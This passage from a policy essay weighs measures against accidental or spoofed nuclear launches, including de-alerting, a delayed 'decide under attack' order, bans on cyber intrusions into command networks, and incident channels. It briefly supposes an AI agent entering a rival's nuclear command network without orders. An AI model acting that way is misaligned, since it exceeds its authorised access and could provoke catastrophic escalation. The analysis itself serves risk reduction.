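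The other objection, which is harder to answer, is that surviving missiles are useless if nobody with authority can order their launch. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* describes how this worried American planners as the Soviet arsenal grew. They feared that an attack might kill the president before he could manage the war, or that leaders might delay while commanders under attack had to choose between using their weapons and losing them. Dropping launch on warning while the command system remained fragile could weaken deterrence, because an enemy who thought a first strike could prevent any launch order might be more tempted to try one.

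Blair (2020), in *Loose Cannons*, accepted that retaliation after an attack required a "robust and enduring" command system, and his proposed reforms included building one. That would take money and years, but it would reduce the fear of hacking more than waiting to retaliate would on its own, because leaders who expect to lose contact with their forces have a reason to fire early even if no rule requires it.

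### Lower alert levels

Taking weapons off high alert adds a physical delay before launch. Blair recalled an emergency message that reached his underground launch centre in Montana around midnight during the Cold War. He and his crewmate took the launch keys and codes from their safe and strapped themselves into their chairs. If the warheads or another essential part had been stored miles away, the crew could not have launched anything for hours or days, whatever their orders.

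A lower alert level is one of the few measures that work against a forged launch order with valid codes. It also stops a president from acting on a false alarm before the facts become clear. Since 1998, India has sponsored a UN resolution that criticises hair-trigger alerts, according to News India Times, and has argued for measures to lower alert levels.

The greatest danger is that both sides would start to return their forces to alert in a crisis. Each might mistake the other's precautions for preparations to attack, and the one that finished first would have a temporary advantage. Missiles waiting for their warheads would also be tempting targets. Keeping some submarines at sea and ready to fire would reduce the incentive to race, but those submarines could still act on a mistaken or forged order. Lower alert levels therefore help most in quiet times, when false alarms are easiest to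 dismiss anyway, and much less once a government has begun to put its forces back on alert.

### An order that a president can take back

James Winnefeld, a former commander of NORAD, proposed a compromise between firing at once and doing nothing. He called it "decide under attack". Winnefeld (2019), in *A Commonsense Policy for Avoiding a Disastrous Nuclear Decision*, describes an extra option for a president who receives a serious warning but isn't sure that it is true:

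1. The president orders a retaliatory strike that will begin in a few hours. It would use submarines, bombers that had taken off at once and any land-based missiles that survived.
2. If the warning was false, the command system is still intact, and the president cancels the strike.
3. If the attack was real and the president survives, he or she can let the order stand or change it in the light of what has happened.
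4. If the attack killed the president and destroyed the command system, the remaining forces carry out the order.

Winnefeld wanted to keep a president from either failing to respond to a real attack or launching irrevocably on a false alarm. Many exercises he had watched convinced him that a president would probably be uncertain in the minutes available to decide. With a delayed order, the president would not have to choose between these risks while uncertain. An enemy would also have less to gain from striking Washington, because the order would already have gone out.

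The option's drawback is that the forces will fire unless somebody stops them. Winnefeld considered the danger minuscule, because a mistaken launch would require a false warning, a presidential order and then either the loss of the whole command system in peacetime or a president who became incapacitated with no successor available. He is probably right about accidental false alarms, since a faulty sensor would not disable the command system or incapacitate the president.

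Falcone and colleagues, who support the idea, concede that an adversary could cause those events together by making several warning systems show a false attack, provoking the order and then disrupting communications. They reply that the delay gives more time to detect the deception, and that many ordinary communication channels would still work because no bombs had fallen.

A rough calculation with invented numbers shows how much depends on that reply. Suppose a president who can only launch immediately would do so in 1 of 10 convincing false alarms. If the same president could order a delayed launch, he or she would do so in 5 of 10, because a delayed order seems safe.

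| Chance that the cancellation fails to get through | Chance of a mistaken launch per false alarm |
|---|---|
| No delayed option | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 1 in 5 | 1 in 10 |
| 1 in 2 | 1 in 4 |

The delayed order is far safer than an immediate one if cancellations almost always get through, but more dangerous if an intruder can block half of them. Requiring the forces to check for independent signs of a nuclear attack before they fire would reduce this danger. Perimeter reportedly does something similar by checking for explosions first. Winnefeld says his option differs from Perimeter because the president remains in control, but a president who loses contact with the forces also loses that control.

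A president can already recall bombers after ordering an attack, but Winnefeld argues that they are a small part of the arsenal, are rarely on alert and might not survive or stay in contact. Others may say that his proposal makes land-based missiles unnecessary, since most of them would probably be lost while the president waited. He would keep them in case the other weapons had a technical failure, and so that the president could still fire immediately if certain of an attack.

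That last choice limits the benefit, because a president who is wrongly certain could still fire at once. The delayed order therefore helps most when the warning is ambiguous. Launching bombers as a precaution could also alarm the other side, so Falcone and colleagues suggest keeping them on the ground in some cases.

### Agreements with rivals

A country can improve its own warning system, but it cannot by itself remove a rival's fear of being hacked. One possible agreement is a ban on cyber operations against NC3, which would give military planners a clear rule to build into their operations and AI agents. It might also discourage the secret break-ins that lead a government to think it has disarmed its rival.

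Such a ban would be hard to define because nuclear and conventional forces often share networks. To make it precise, each side would have to tell the other which networks carry nuclear messages, information that would be valuable to an attacker. A ban that allowed spying would permit the intrusions that a government is most likely to mistake for preparation for an attack, while both sides would have a strong motive to cheat on one that forbade it. The ban could also make an accidental intrusion more dangerous, since the victim would see a broken promise as well as a security breach.

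Sisson and Jiang's September 2026 proposals include red lines, which are acts that governments agree in advance to treat as unacceptable. One red line that would fit the danger they describe is a ban on AI agents entering another country's nuclear command network. Developers and militaries could then design their agents to stop when they detect signs of such a network. The ban would be better at preventing deliberate intrusions than those caused by a malfunctioning agent, so governments would still need a way to explain an accident.

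The United States and China took a step towards one that month. After a summit between Trump and Xi, Washington announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, according to Axios. The next exchange was due by November, but it is unclear whether it took place. The channel covers AI incidents in general, and neither it nor the dialogue settles what either country would disclose about a break-in to a nuclear network.

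A communication channel between rival governments could help most when one fears an attack during a crisis. If an agent entered a rival's network without orders, its government could quickly admit the intrusion and share technical details that investigators could check, which would give the rival a reason to wait. The officials who answer would need permission to share these details without first consulting their leaders, which would be a large change for Beijing. Written messages with authentication codes would be harder to fake than a voice on the telephone. But a government planning an attack could use the channel to claim that an intrusion was an accident, so the victim should check its systems before relying on the explanation.

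### Why promises are hard to verify

Inspectors can count missile silos and submarines, partly from satellite images. Kimball notes that governments could therefore verify a freeze on the number of launchers from a distance. But satellites cannot detect whether a person or a program wrote the threat assessment that reached a president. The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries may have no means of verifying human control of one another's weapons.

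An inspection inside a command post would not be conclusive either. The hosts could demonstrate one version of the software and install another after the inspectors left. Nuclear states also have good reason to refuse a full inspection, because it would reveal where the system was vulnerable. Even honest hosts might struggle to prove how closely officers would examine a recommendation in a future crisis.

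Kimball suggests that countries regularly report to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in NC3 and what they do to limit the risks. The Assembly's resolution asks states to share such information voluntarily, "without prejudice to national security". Such reports can't prove anything, but they could reveal disagreements about what "human control" means. For example, a country might learn that its rival counts it as human control when a supervisor has a few seconds to cancel a launch.

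Lack of verification matters less when a government has its own reasons to keep a promise. Most leaders want to make the launch decision themselves, and every country benefits from reducing its own false alarms. Verification matters more when a government fears losing its leaders in a first strike, because it may secretly automate retaliation while promising not to. A country needs no promise from a rival to conduct fail-safe reviews or give crews raw data, so it can do both before negotiating.

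The ratings below are judgements rather than measurements, and each assumes that a government applies the measure seriously.

| Measure | Accident | Spoofing | Takeover | Crisis fear | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promise of human control | Some help | Little | Some, if no machine can order a launch | Little | Allows AI-written advice |
| Physical gap between AI and launch authority | Some help | Little | Strong against orders issued through the AI | Some help | People can carry a false conclusion across it |
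| Independent sensors and software | Strong | Strong | Some help | Some help | Fails if the data passes through shared equipment |
| Raw data for crews | Strong | Some help | Some help | Little | Needs time and practised skills |
| Stated uncertainty | Some help | Little | Little | Little | A skilled attacker can make false data look certain |
| Adversarial tests and fail-safe reviews | Some help | Some help | Strong, if repairs follow | Some help | Results are secret and go out of date |
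| No launch on warning | Strong | Strong against a faked attack | Little | Helps if the command system can survive | Leaders may fear losing contact with their forces |
| Lower alert levels | Strong | Strong against a faked attack | Strong against a forged order | Helps in calm times, may worsen a crisis | Both sides may race to restore readiness |
| Delayed order | Strong | Strong, unless the attacker can block a cancellation | May increase the danger | Some help | Forces fire unless somebody stops them |
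| Ban on cyber operations against NC3 | None | Little | Some help | Some help | Hard to define or verify |
| Incident channel and red lines | Some help | Some help | Little | Strong if officials answer quickly | A rival may not believe a true explanation |
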